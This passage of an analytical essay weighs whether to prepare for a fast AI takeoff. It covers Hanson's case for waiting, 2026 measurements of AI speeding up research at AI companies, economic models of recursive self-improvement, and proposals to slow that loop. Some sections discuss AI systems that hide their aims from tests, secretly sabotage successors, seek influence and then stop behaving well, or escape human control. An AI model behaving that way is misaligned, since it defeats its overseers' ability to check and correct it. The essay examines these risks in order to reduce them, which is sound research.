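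In 2017 Hanson argued that the scenario requires more than very intelligent machines and rapid economic growth. A team that is small on a global scale must also improve its AI so quickly that within hours to months it becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined, including every rival team. Otherwise, he expects law, competition, social norms and politics to keep AI systems in check, as they already do with companies and governments, which are more powerful than any individual. People could then deal with most problems after seeing what the systems are like.

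He doubts an explosion because innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning it rarely comes in a few large steps. In every academic field, the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. Records of the best locomotive of each period show some jumps, but the largest jumps account for only a small part of the total improvement.

Lumpiness also affects how early people need to start preparing. Suppose human-level AI is expected in 200 years. If it depends on one unpredictable breakthrough, the chance of it arriving next year is about 1 in 200, which may be enough to justify immediate work. But if it needs thousands of small improvements, it might take 180 to 220 years, and hardly anyone needs to prepare yet. In 2019 Hanson thought AI was at least a century away.

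Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, added that money invested now will pay for much more analysis later. At a real return of 5% a year, it would grow more than elevenfold in fifty years, but only about 16% in three. He asked why people who reject the fast takeoff scenario still consider early work on controlling AI especially valuable. He did not want such work to stop altogether, and he did not object to groups with small budgets studying unlikely scenarios.

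Hanson and the two Oxford researchers broadly agree that early work has a special purpose if there will be no chance to respond later, but they disagree about how often that will be the case. With the figures from the earlier example, a fast takeoff is the better target if its probability is above about 9%. Someone who puts it at 1% should work on gradual trajectories instead, or perhaps invest the money if AI is also a century away.

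### Reasons for urgency without a sudden explosion

*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* gives four reasons to work early even if no single system suddenly takes over:

- Property rights may not survive a large gap in ability between humans and AI systems, even if many systems improve together.
- Making an AI system share human values may be expensive both to design and to run. If companies deploy cheaper systems without this protection first, safer ones may never catch up.
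- AI systems may take control of the economy slowly by their own standards but quickly by human ones, leaving little time to solve the problem.
- Highly capable systems may be able to change what people believe and value, so that people who still own property no longer use it as they would have wished.

These reasons are "disjunctive" because any one of them could be enough. None of them is a claim that AI will arrive soon, and the post's author admitted to knowing of no really good argument that it would. The author relied partly on philosophical questions about human values that might take a century to answer. Hanson doubted that such philosophy would help much, and thought people could do plenty of useful work once they saw actual systems.

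They also disagreed about what people can save for later. Hanson said that solving a problem mostly takes resources, and that resources saved now grow over time. The author replied that this may be true of money but not of researchers, whose numbers don't grow because they stay out of the field. If a shortage of good researchers limits the field now, it will probably still do so when the warnings are clearer, and the saved money will then join a large pool that is already hard to spend well. This is a good answer to the advice to invest, but it doesn't show that researchers should work on AI now instead of another urgent problem, which Hanson could still recommend.

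In a discussion of Hanson's 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that gradual change can still end in a takeover. The participant imagined an island that hires European workers and buys European goods from 1500 onwards, but forbids its own people to learn how the technology works. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the islanders a hundred to one and run almost everything, and the islanders' early position as employers gives them little protection. A sceptic answered that AI systems might not band together against humans. The example doesn't answer this objection, because making all the newcomers European assumes that they would side with each other. It does show that a slow transition helps people only if they use the time to respond.

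Any of these dangers could justify early work on a gradual trajectory, but only if something useful can be done early. Another participant said the whole argument holds only if working now is better than investing the money until concrete problems appear.

### Waiting in 2026

Hanson argued for waiting because he thought AI was far away, the relevant systems didn't exist yet, and progress was not lumpy. The first reason now looks much weaker. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) argues that sceptics can no longer dismiss short or medium timelines as speculation, though it allows that technical obstacles or political intervention could still cause a long delay. Someone who thinks the critical period may come within ten years can hardly wait fifty for investments to grow.

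The second has also weakened, and by Hanson's own reasoning this is a reason to start. He said that people could do useful work once they saw the form of the relevant systems. When he later restated his position, he described the chatbots of the time as especially unlike the systems people feared: broadly capable agents that improve themselves and have hidden intentions. AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, so at least one of those differences has shrunk. He could still argue that today's systems are too unlike the dangerous ones for work on them to be useful, but he would need to support that claim.

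The third support may well still hold, since progress could be rapid without large jumps. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson as expecting a transition sometime in the next few centuries that would take roughly a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months. In his restatement, he thought a decade was "plenty of time" for ordinary testing to reveal problems with alignment. That view assumes the tests would catch a system that conceals its aims.

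People who expect rapid change have since raised a different argument for waiting. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), MacAskill and Davidson discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money during the explosion instead of before it. Investments might grow by a factor of 10 to 100, and AI workers would remove the difficulty of hiring. But MacAskill worries that good philanthropy may depend on real-world lessons that AI labour can't speed up. The case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

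In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested large donors might give about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. She recommends 30% to 50%. Future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow as well. In her example, a donor's billion dollars is half of all philanthropic funding this year, but if the donor waits until it has grown to ten billion, it may be one hundredth of a trillion-dollar total. If impact depends on a donor's share of the total, the later donation would have a fiftieth of the impact despite being ten times larger.

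This is Cotton-Barratt and Ord's reasoning applied to money. Saving also works only if the takeoff lasts long enough to spend the savings. In a takeoff of a few weeks, a foundation might barely have time to approve its first grants, so anyone who wants to help in that scenario has to fund the work beforehand.

### Garfinkel's comparison of tractability

In 2020, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, questioned the claim, granted so far in this section, that gradual trajectories are easier to work on. He thought that the more gradual AI progress is, the more two other dangers matter relative to alignment failures: instability, and the world settling into a bad state that is hard to leave, such as a permanent arms race. He thought both were probably less tractable than alignment.

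Alignment is partly a technical problem, so enough research would probably solve it, even if that takes a very large amount. But avoiding a bad permanent state might require stable international institutions far stronger than any that have existed. Political obstacles could make these institutions impossible to create, however many good researchers worked on the problem.

Alignment could be solvable with enough research and still not be tractable. If it needs a million times the present effort, doubling that effort may achieve little, while a modest treaty could make a bad outcome somewhat less likely without any new world institution. Gradual trajectories also contain alignment problems, which may be the easiest of all to study, but companies have commercial reasons to solve many of them. The work they leave undone may be mostly political, so an extra person could be most needed on work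 much harder than the experiments that make gradual trajectories look tractable.

Garfinkel concluded that it was at least plausible that safety and governance researchers would do the most good by focusing on sudden scenarios, in which one extremely capable system emerges from a single project, even if those scenarios were unlikely. They would still do some work that helps in several scenarios, and some on present-day problems to build skills and a reputation. He said this conclusion made him uncomfortable in a way he had not fully worked out. He was more confident that people should put more effort into finding out how tractable different ways of influencing the future are, and how likely the less familiar risks are.

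His discomfort is understandable, because the conclusion leads many people to prepare for something that will probably not happen. But if people choose the most feasible work, a company might soon have done the same work anyway. A plan for the first week of a fast takeoff may be hard to write and impossible to test properly, but it could still be worth more than the easier work if nobody else would have written one before it was needed. The work people can do well today can therefore be different from the work that will make the most difference over the whole period.

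## What can be learned about recursive self-improvement now

People can already do useful research on rapid self-improvement, although the argument from tractability assumes they can't. They can estimate whether the feedback loop would sustain itself, measure how far it has already gone, look for ways to keep AI systems safe while it runs, and try to govern its pace. The estimates and measurements improved a good deal in 2026, mostly because there was now a loop to measure. Safety and governance are harder, but both include projects that people could start immediately.

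### When the loop sustains itself

Suppose AI systems do all of a company's AI research, and the company adds no staff or chips. The first doubling of capability takes 12 months, and each doubling triples the amount of research the systems do per month. But each doubling also needs more work than the last, because the easier ideas have been used up. If each needs twice as much work, the second doubling takes 8 months, the third takes about 5, and all later doublings fit within three years of the start. If each needs four times as much, the second takes 16 months and the third about 21, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

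So even with full automation, the loop speeds up by itself only if research output rises faster than new ideas get harder to find. The first case could not continue forever, because it would require infinitely many doublings within three years. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that growth in finite systems usually slows long before that and follows an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI research.

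A group of nine economists, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the general condition. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of capability needs half as much computation. Let $\dot{A}$ be the rate at which research improves it, and $C$ the capability of the AI systems. An elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage by which $Y$ rises when $X$ rises by 1%. With all outside inputs held fixed, progress accelerates if

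$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term covers the effect of past progress on new progress, which is negative if the best ideas are running out. The second term is the loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. If the first term is −0.4 and the second is 1.2, the total is 0.8 and growth slows. If the second term is 1.5 instead, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. In traditional industries, which have no such loop, the total is well below 1.

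### A first estimate of the loop's strength

To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as a product of three quantities, and the product must again exceed 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

- **Return to research effort.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, so they set this to 1.
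- **Effect of better algorithms on capability.** They estimate it at 6.5, from the relation between models' index scores and the computation used to train them.
- **Effect of capability on research effort.** They have almost no direct evidence for this, so they ask how large it would have to be.

The answer is $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, so switching to it would have had to raise the company's research productivity by about 15%.

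For comparison, the economists looked at the 16 points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. At that time, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points would be about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The economists conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but seem to be getting stronger.

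On these figures the product is about 0.56. Each improvement leads to another about 0.56 times as large, and the whole series adds up to about 2.3 times the original improvement. As long as people keep adding chips and researchers, a loop can therefore more than double the rate of progress without being able to sustain itself, so a burst of rapid progress is not enough to show that the threshold has been crossed.

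The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Staff probably overstate how much AI helps them, and their own tasks speed up more than research as a whole, which also depends on computation. But the economists list a newer estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. All else equal, that lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, so the 9% would be enough. Recent gains may also have been larger than the average over all 16 points. If productivity doubled over the first twelve points and again over the last four, the recent gain was about 19% per point.

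In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the economists' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Better data could narrow this disagreement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents another model and identifies further quantities to measure, such as how much of an improvement carries over into the next system and how long each development cycle takes.

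### What could stall the loop

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training has two necessary parts and AI can speed up only one of them. If each part uses half the computation, nearly eliminating the computation for one only doubles overall efficiency. Progress would surge and then stall until AI could improve the other part too. Some methods can also yield only limited gains. For example, software that already uses a chip at 50% of its potential can at most double its efficiency.

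Other bottlenecks are shortages of data and of chips for running experiments. There is also some evidence that many algorithmic improvements deliver their full benefit only in very large training runs. If so, a company with excellent AI researchers and a fixed supply of chips would accumulate ideas that it could not fully use. It may be able to buy more chips as more capable AI brings in more revenue, but building data centres takes longer than writing code.

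*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot picking apples. If the robot can only reach the lower branches, it will work quickly for a while and then run out of fruit. The analogy suggests testing agents on a task where people have already made the easy improvements.

METR did something close to this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each 1% speed-up took roughly 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. METR then gave six AI models a highly optimised version and let each spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a speed-up of about 4%, though METR stresses that its estimate of human costs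 is very uncertain. A small model in a public contest is also an imperfect stand-in for a company's largest training runs.

This was a useful experiment on self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another, in which research teams receive randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation to see which limits progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computation or both. Companies could also publish how they divide their research spending, since there are almost no public data on how much of it goes to running AI systems as researchers.

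Researchers can estimate the strength of the self-improvement loop. Their estimates so far are imprecise, but they know which quantities matter and how to measure them better.

### What the companies report about themselves

Measuring how far recursive self-improvement has progressed is also feasible, although most of the data belong to the companies pursuing it. Anthropic credited 26% of its research to its AI model Claude in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and the share of work done by AI does not measure how much faster research is going. If AI takes over a quarter of the work but another step holds up every project, results may arrive hardly any sooner.

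OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human labour. However, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities.

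OpenAI warns that research as a whole will probably not speed up as much as these figures suggest. As agents take over some tasks, the ones they cannot do take up more of people's time and become the bottleneck. An hour of agent work may also be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's, especially if the agent spends it on an experiment that nobody would otherwise have thought worth running.

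The weakness of self-assessment is that companies choose what to measure and have reasons to want particular answers. They may want to impress investors, or to avoid the precautions that a high reading would require. In February, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk from automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that it did not adequately support this claim. Among its complaints, METR criticised the size and wording of a staff survey and thought the argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

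The measurement matters because Anthropic has committed to stronger precautions once its AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point, and it invited METR to check (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*).

### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks on the check between August and October 2026. It examined test scores for released and unreleased models, examined computation and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, at least on tasks that are easy to score. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

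The estimates depend on the method and on which models are included:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall range | 1.3 to 3 times |
| Range across different analyses of the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from other companies included | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported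 a few months earlier. If that doubling were real and applied to research as a whole, it would pass the economists' threshold as long as the new model scored less than about five points higher. But the figure comes partly from informal polls, and such self-reports have been unreliable before.

The main limit on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was secrecy. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check how METR arrived at the 80% figure and have to trust its judgement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result extends to messier work.

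Even so, the investigation changed what many people believed. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times. The unreleased models accounted for much of the change in belief, because someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been a single step up and no lasting change in pace.

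Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had just told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

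The result does not show that the acceleration will compound. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2, so AI makes progress roughly 60% faster. In the simple model above, a loop strength of about 0.4 would maintain that speed-up permanently, well below the 1 needed for self-sustaining growth. But this calculation assumes that the loop's strength is constant and has had its full effect, whereas AI's contribution has been growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that a loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplification. The next few readings will therefore be more informative than this one. If the pace settles near 2, the loop is probably below the threshold, but a steady climb with no extra computation or staff would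 suggest it is above.

Naam still has doubts, and in a later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares popular forecasts with OpenAI's data on its internal research tasks. Between June and October, the length of tasks that agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Because these are real research tasks, this is better evidence about the self-improvement loop than another benchmark record would be. But Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not published anything as detailed, so the two sets of findings may describe companies at different stages.

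A law requiring companies to publish comparable figures might help this research more than doubling the number of outside analysts who estimate them. OpenAI says it would support requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues call such tracking a relatively modest measure that could have disproportionate benefits, since it would improve forecasts and might help people steer that progress.

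### Keeping systems safe while the loop runs

The hope for safety is that recursive self-improvement will also help solve the problems it creates. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. But it admits that it does not know how to reach full self-improvement safely and cannot assume that safety research will keep pace.

AI probably speeds up some kinds of research more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where results are easy to check. Researchers can time a training run to see whether a change made it faster. Checking that a system is honest is much harder, since it may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Recursive self-improvement could therefore speed up capabilities research more than the work meant to keep those capabilities under control.

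Human checking also limits the total gain. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, reviewing code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of it. If checking takes 10% of a project and AI makes the rest instantaneous, the project goes ten times faster, but only twice as fast if checking takes 50%. Safety projects that need a lot of human judgement would therefore fall behind projects that need less, even if AI were equally good at the rest of the work.

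A team could now plant mistakes in safety studies written by AI and count how many reviewers find, with and without help from another AI system. If help raised the share found from 40% to 70%, the team would know more about how far to trust automated safety research. It still would not know whether reviewers can catch a system that is more capable than they are and hides its mistakes on purpose.

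Each round of improvement may also leave less time to check a new model before it starts building the next. Suppose a company needs two months to examine a model thoroughly and produces a new generation every six months. If progress becomes four times as fast, a new generation arrives every six weeks, before the company has finished examining the last one. The company then has to shorten the examination, delay the next generation or let an unexamined system do research. It is feasible to prepare faster examinations and to decide in advance when to stop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that securing and monitoring AI systems becomes much more important if they can fully build their own successors.

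Errors can also build up over generations. If each system has a 95% chance of passing its intended goals on to the next, the chance that they survive ten handovers is about 60%. Researchers can study a single handover today by having one model help train another and comparing the two, but the tenth would involve systems and methods that do not exist yet. If the chance of success falls as systems become less like today's, results from the first few handovers will make later ones look safer than they are.

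The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that AI systems would have reasons to avoid recursive self-improvement. A system that improves itself risks creating a successor with different goals, which could threaten the original much as a superhuman AI could threaten people. Even copying its own goal might not help. Salib gives the example of a system rewarded for the paper clips it makes itself. A successor with a copy of that goal is rewarded only for its own paper clips, so the two become rivals. Salib predicts that progress will pause around human level if AI systems get to decide, because they will recognise the danger before they can solve it.

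This lowers the probability of a loop that AI systems start on their own initiative. It has less bearing on the existing loop, in which companies decide what to build and AI systems do assigned tasks. Reluctance could slow that loop only if systems refused or secretly did bad work, and secret sabotage would itself be a safety failure. A system that solved the problem might also make its successors loyal to its own goals rather than people's. Researchers can partly test Salib's argument by checking whether models perform worse when asked to build a replacement with different goals.

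The premise of the argument from tractability therefore fits safety best, but only partly. People can study how to check AI research, how to speed up examinations and how goals survive one handover, but nobody has a convincing way to guarantee the result of many handovers. The feasible work is useful if it keeps early systems trustworthy enough to help with the rest, which may not be possible in the time available.

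### Governing the pace

If safety research cannot keep up with the loop, the alternative is to slow the loop down, and several of the people running it now say they want this. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic has called for a verifiable global way to slow or pause development, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later urged all the leading companies to slow down together. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

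Such statements are easy to make, and each company would prefer its rivals to slow down too. An agreement needs a measure of pace that the parties trust and a way to check compliance. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports a proposal from OpenAI to track perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A fall in perplexity shows that the first stage of training has improved. The measure is simple, but it would miss gains from later stages of training, so a company could speed up those stages without appearing to break the agreement.

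OpenAI's own restrictions show that a limit can also fail if the computation it frees moves to other models. In August 2026, the company tightened security around its most capable model, Astra, because it might be able to carry out cyberattacks. Over the following week, the computation assigned to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but work on other models grew enough to offset about 85% of the fall. The restriction may still have contained Astra, as intended, but a rule meant to slow the whole self-improvement loop would have to cover how the freed chips are used. This is a small piece of evidence from one company, but it is more useful than guessing what a pause would do.

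Politics can affect the pace of recursive self-improvement without any agreement on AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations would slow a self-improvement loop that depends on computation, though the opponents were not necessarily thinking about self-improvement, and developers may build elsewhere.

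The dispute over Anthropic's threshold also matters here, because a company that decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold for precautions can be sincere and still act late. For a pace limit to bind several rivals, outsiders will need more access than METR had, or at least permission to publish more of what they see. How to verify a limit without revealing trade secrets is a well-defined research problem that people can work on before any government has agreed to a limit.

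*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives a broader account of what must be done early. They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, forcing people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions quickly. These might concern new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy, the resources of outer space or the moral status of digital beings. Society can leave some, but not all, of these problems until advanced AI can help. Trustworthy AI advice would come too late if a small group had already seized power, or if the first rules on who owns resources in space had already become permanent.

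A useful test for governance work on a fast takeoff is whether it can wait. A detailed tax policy for an automated economy probably can, because people will later understand that economy better and have AI to help design the policy. Limits on who can command a company's most powerful systems probably need to be set beforehand, because whoever holds that power might block them later. Drafting such rules is feasible now, but whether governments and companies will adopt them is much less certain, and more research can only partly change that.

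### How the evidence changes the comparison

The findings of 2026 make a fast takeoff driven by self-improvement more probable than it seemed a year earlier. AI is probably already speeding up research substantially at one leading company, and METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration. These findings most strongly support a takeoff that is fast but smooth. They are weaker evidence for the sudden jump that Yudkowsky described in 2008, because the self-improvement loop is running inside companies and producing a measurable trend.

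They also make research on this scenario more tractable, which can greatly change the result of the rule for weighing scenarios. In the earlier worked example, the two cases broke even when the gradual one received 40 times as much effort. Suppose the probability of a fast takeoff rises from 20% to 35%, and research on it goes from a tenth to a fifth as tractable as research on a gradual trajectory. The break-even ratio then falls to $(0.65/0.35) \times 5$, or about 9. These numbers are illustrative, and the fast case is also becoming less neglected as economists, evaluators and companies start to work on it.

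Tractability also varies between tasks, which a single ratio doesn't show. Measuring the self-improvement loop may be about as tractable as good research on a gradual trajectory, and the results help in both scenarios because they show which one is under way. Ensuring that an AI's goals survive many rounds of redesign may be far less than a tenth as tractable. Someone who reads METR's report as a reason to work on fast takeoff in general could still choose a project with little chance of success.

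The same evidence suggests that less time is available. If Cotra's naive extrapolation were right, a five-year research programme would come too late, and training new researchers would achieve little. An outside team with access could still repeat METR's measurements within months, and a company could decide next week what pace of progress would make it stop to examine its models. As rapid self-improvement becomes more likely, even sound projects lose value if they are slow, and the best work is more likely to be something people can finish soon.

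## Whether low tractability justifies neglecting a risk factor

A group that has looked hard for useful research on rapid self-improvement and found none may neglect the subject, according to the argument from tractability. But a fast takeoff driven by self-improvement is also a risk factor, so it can make things worse even for people who would rather work on something else. Whether they may neglect it depends on what "neglect" means.

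### Three meanings of "neglect"

Neglecting a risk factor can mean doing no research on it, making no attempt to change how likely it is, or planning as if it did not exist. Earthquakes show how much these differ. Nobody can reliably predict when the next one will strike, so a town with a small budget has good reason not to pay for research on prediction. Nobody can make earthquakes less likely in most places either, but companies that cause small ones by pumping waste water underground can cause fewer by pumping less. Even if a town can neither predict nor prevent earthquakes, it should still plan for them when it builds its hospital.

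Low tractability is a good reason not to fund the research on prediction, because tractability measures what extra effort on that research would achieve. It doesn't measure the value of regulating the pumping, which involves different people and obstacles, so somebody has to estimate the tractability of regulation separately. Low tractability is also never a reason to design the hospital as if the ground will never shake, since sturdy walls matter more, if anything, when nobody can give a warning.

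So even if research on rapid self-improvement is infeasible, that is only a reason not to research it. People need further reasons to ignore it in their plans or to make no attempt to prevent it.

### Making a fast takeoff rarer or less deadly

Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes two ways AI could gradually go wrong. In one, AI becomes very good at achieving easily measured goals, such as higher profits or fewer reported crimes, and society drifts away from what people actually care about. In the other, training produces AI systems that seek influence. These systems make themselves useful at first, then stop behaving well once people depend on them too heavily to recover if many fail together. Christiano adds that "fast takeoff can be a key risk factor", though he would be scared even if people had several years.

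He thinks the basic problems would be much the same in a fast takeoff, but would arise inside one AI laboratory because there would be less time to deploy AI widely. Some safety work therefore helps at any speed. A better test for influence-seeking would be useful wherever an influence-seeking system appeared, provided people could run the test quickly enough. Keeping hospitals and power grids able to run without AI would help people recover from widespread failures in a gradual trajectory, but would help much less if a system escaped human control before anyone outside the laboratory had come to depend on it.

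A simple calculation shows how a risk factor adds to the total danger. Let $p$ be the probability of a fast takeoff, $f$ the chance of catastrophe if takeoff is fast, and $g$ the chance if it is gradual. The total risk is

$$r = pf + (1 - p)g$$

For illustration, suppose $p$ is 0.3, $f$ is 0.5 and $g$ is 0.1. The total risk is then $0.15 + 0.07 = 0.22$. Fast takeoff accounts for about two thirds of that risk, although it is less than half as likely as a gradual trajectory.

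| Change | Total risk | Points saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | – |
| Fast takeoff 5 points less likely (30% to 25%) | 20% | 2 |
| Fast takeoff 5 points less deadly (50% to 45%) | 20.5% | 1.5 |
| Gradual trajectory 5 points less deadly (10% to 5%) | 18.5% | 3.5 |

Making a fast takeoff one percentage point less likely lowers total risk by 0.4 points, because it moves that probability from futures with a 50% risk to futures with a 10% risk. Making a fast takeoff one point less deadly lowers total risk by only 0.3 points, because it matters only if a fast takeoff happens. A five-point reduction would lower total risk most if it applied to the danger of a gradual trajectory, but that means halving the danger, which may be much harder than reducing a 50% risk by a tenth. If people could instead reduce any one of the three quantities by a tenth of its value, total risk would fall by 1.5 points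 if they made a fast takeoff less deadly, 1.2 if they made it less likely, and 0.7 if they made a gradual trajectory less deadly.

In the table, a five-point fall in likelihood and a five-point fall in deadliness are worth nearly the same, so the choice between them depends mostly on how tractable each is. Suppose a year of work on an agreement to slow automated AI research has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a fast takeoff five points less likely, while a year of technical research has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making it five points less deadly. The work on the agreement is then worth about 13 times as much. If rival governments are determined to race, the technical research could easily be worth more. In either case, the difficulty of the technical research is no evidence of how hard the politics is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord treated the two separately when they urged people to push towards a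 slow takeoff.

An attempt to change the likelihood could also backfire, as a pause would if it ended in a sudden jump. Any estimate of how well the attempt would work should include that possibility.

### What goes wrong when plans leave the factor out

Someone who plans as if a fast takeoff could not happen will put the total risk at 10% instead of 22%. More importantly, they will ignore the effect that some decisions have on $p$.

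Imagine a company deciding whether to let AI systems do much more of its research. The systems would help with safety, which would lower the danger in a gradual trajectory from 10% to 8%. But they would also speed up the development of better AI, which would raise the probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 35%. To a planner who considers only gradual trajectories, the change looks like an improvement of two points. The actual total is

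$$0.35 \times 0.5 + 0.65 \times 0.08 = 0.227$$

so the change makes a catastrophe slightly more likely. The company would come out ahead only if the probability of a fast takeoff rose by less than about 3.3 points.

To avoid this mistake, the company needs only rough estimates of how likely a fast takeoff is, how dangerous it would be, and how much the decision would change that likelihood or danger. It can make these estimates without knowing how to control a system that has redesigned itself many times. The estimates may be wrong, but leaving the fast takeoff out amounts to setting its probability at zero, and hardly anyone believes it is zero.

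### What scarce effort can justify

Doing no research on an intractable problem is often right, because researchers are scarce and could work on other problems instead. Twenty people who spend five years on a problem without a plan of attack, Hamming's criterion for setting a problem aside, may produce only a list of failed ideas. The same 100 researcher-years could have produced better tests for deception or a cheaper way to monitor AI systems. A problem's importance does not prevent this outcome, and may make it worse if people feel obliged to keep trying.

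The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began a new line of research in 2017 and had concluded by the end of 2020 that the effort had largely failed. According to *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024), the institute had become increasingly pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time. It made policy change and public communication its top priority, though it continued to support some technical research.

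MIRI thus treated pessimism about the research as a reason to change its work, but it still planned around the same danger. According to a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the reasoning is that if people can't speed up alignment research, they have to slow down the development of more capable AI. The commenter also wondered whether staff whom MIRI had probably recruited for their technical knowledge could switch to policy and outreach, which may need quite different skills. The failure of MIRI's earlier research does not show how tractable policy and outreach would be for MIRI in particular.

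MIRI's experience is limited evidence about fast takeoff, because its pessimism concerned alignment as a whole and the failure of one organisation's approach does not mean that every approach will fail. But MIRI's experience does show that capable people can work for years on this kind of problem and make little progress, so defenders of the argument from tractability have a reasonable concern.

MIRI's *AGI Ruin* argues that not everyone can retreat to safe, weak problems, because somebody has to solve the dangerous one. This does not make the dangerous problem tractable, but it does mean that a whole field needs a stronger reason to abandon it than a group of five does.

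### Searching where the light is

Critics of the argument from tractability may suspect that researchers are choosing gradual trajectories because these are easier to work on, like a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a lamppost because the light is better there.

The earliest printed version of the joke known to O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, appeared in the Boston Herald on 24 May 1924 and was about a man groping around at midnight for a $2 bill he had lost on Atlantic Avenue. According to WordDisk's *Drunkard's search*, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan called it "the principle of the drunkard's search" in 1964. He thought the principle spoiled a good deal of work in behavioural science, where researchers can easily end up studying whatever their methods can measure. The moral, according to the University of Cambridge's *The drunk and the lamppost*, is that people should not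 choose a research area just because the light is better there.

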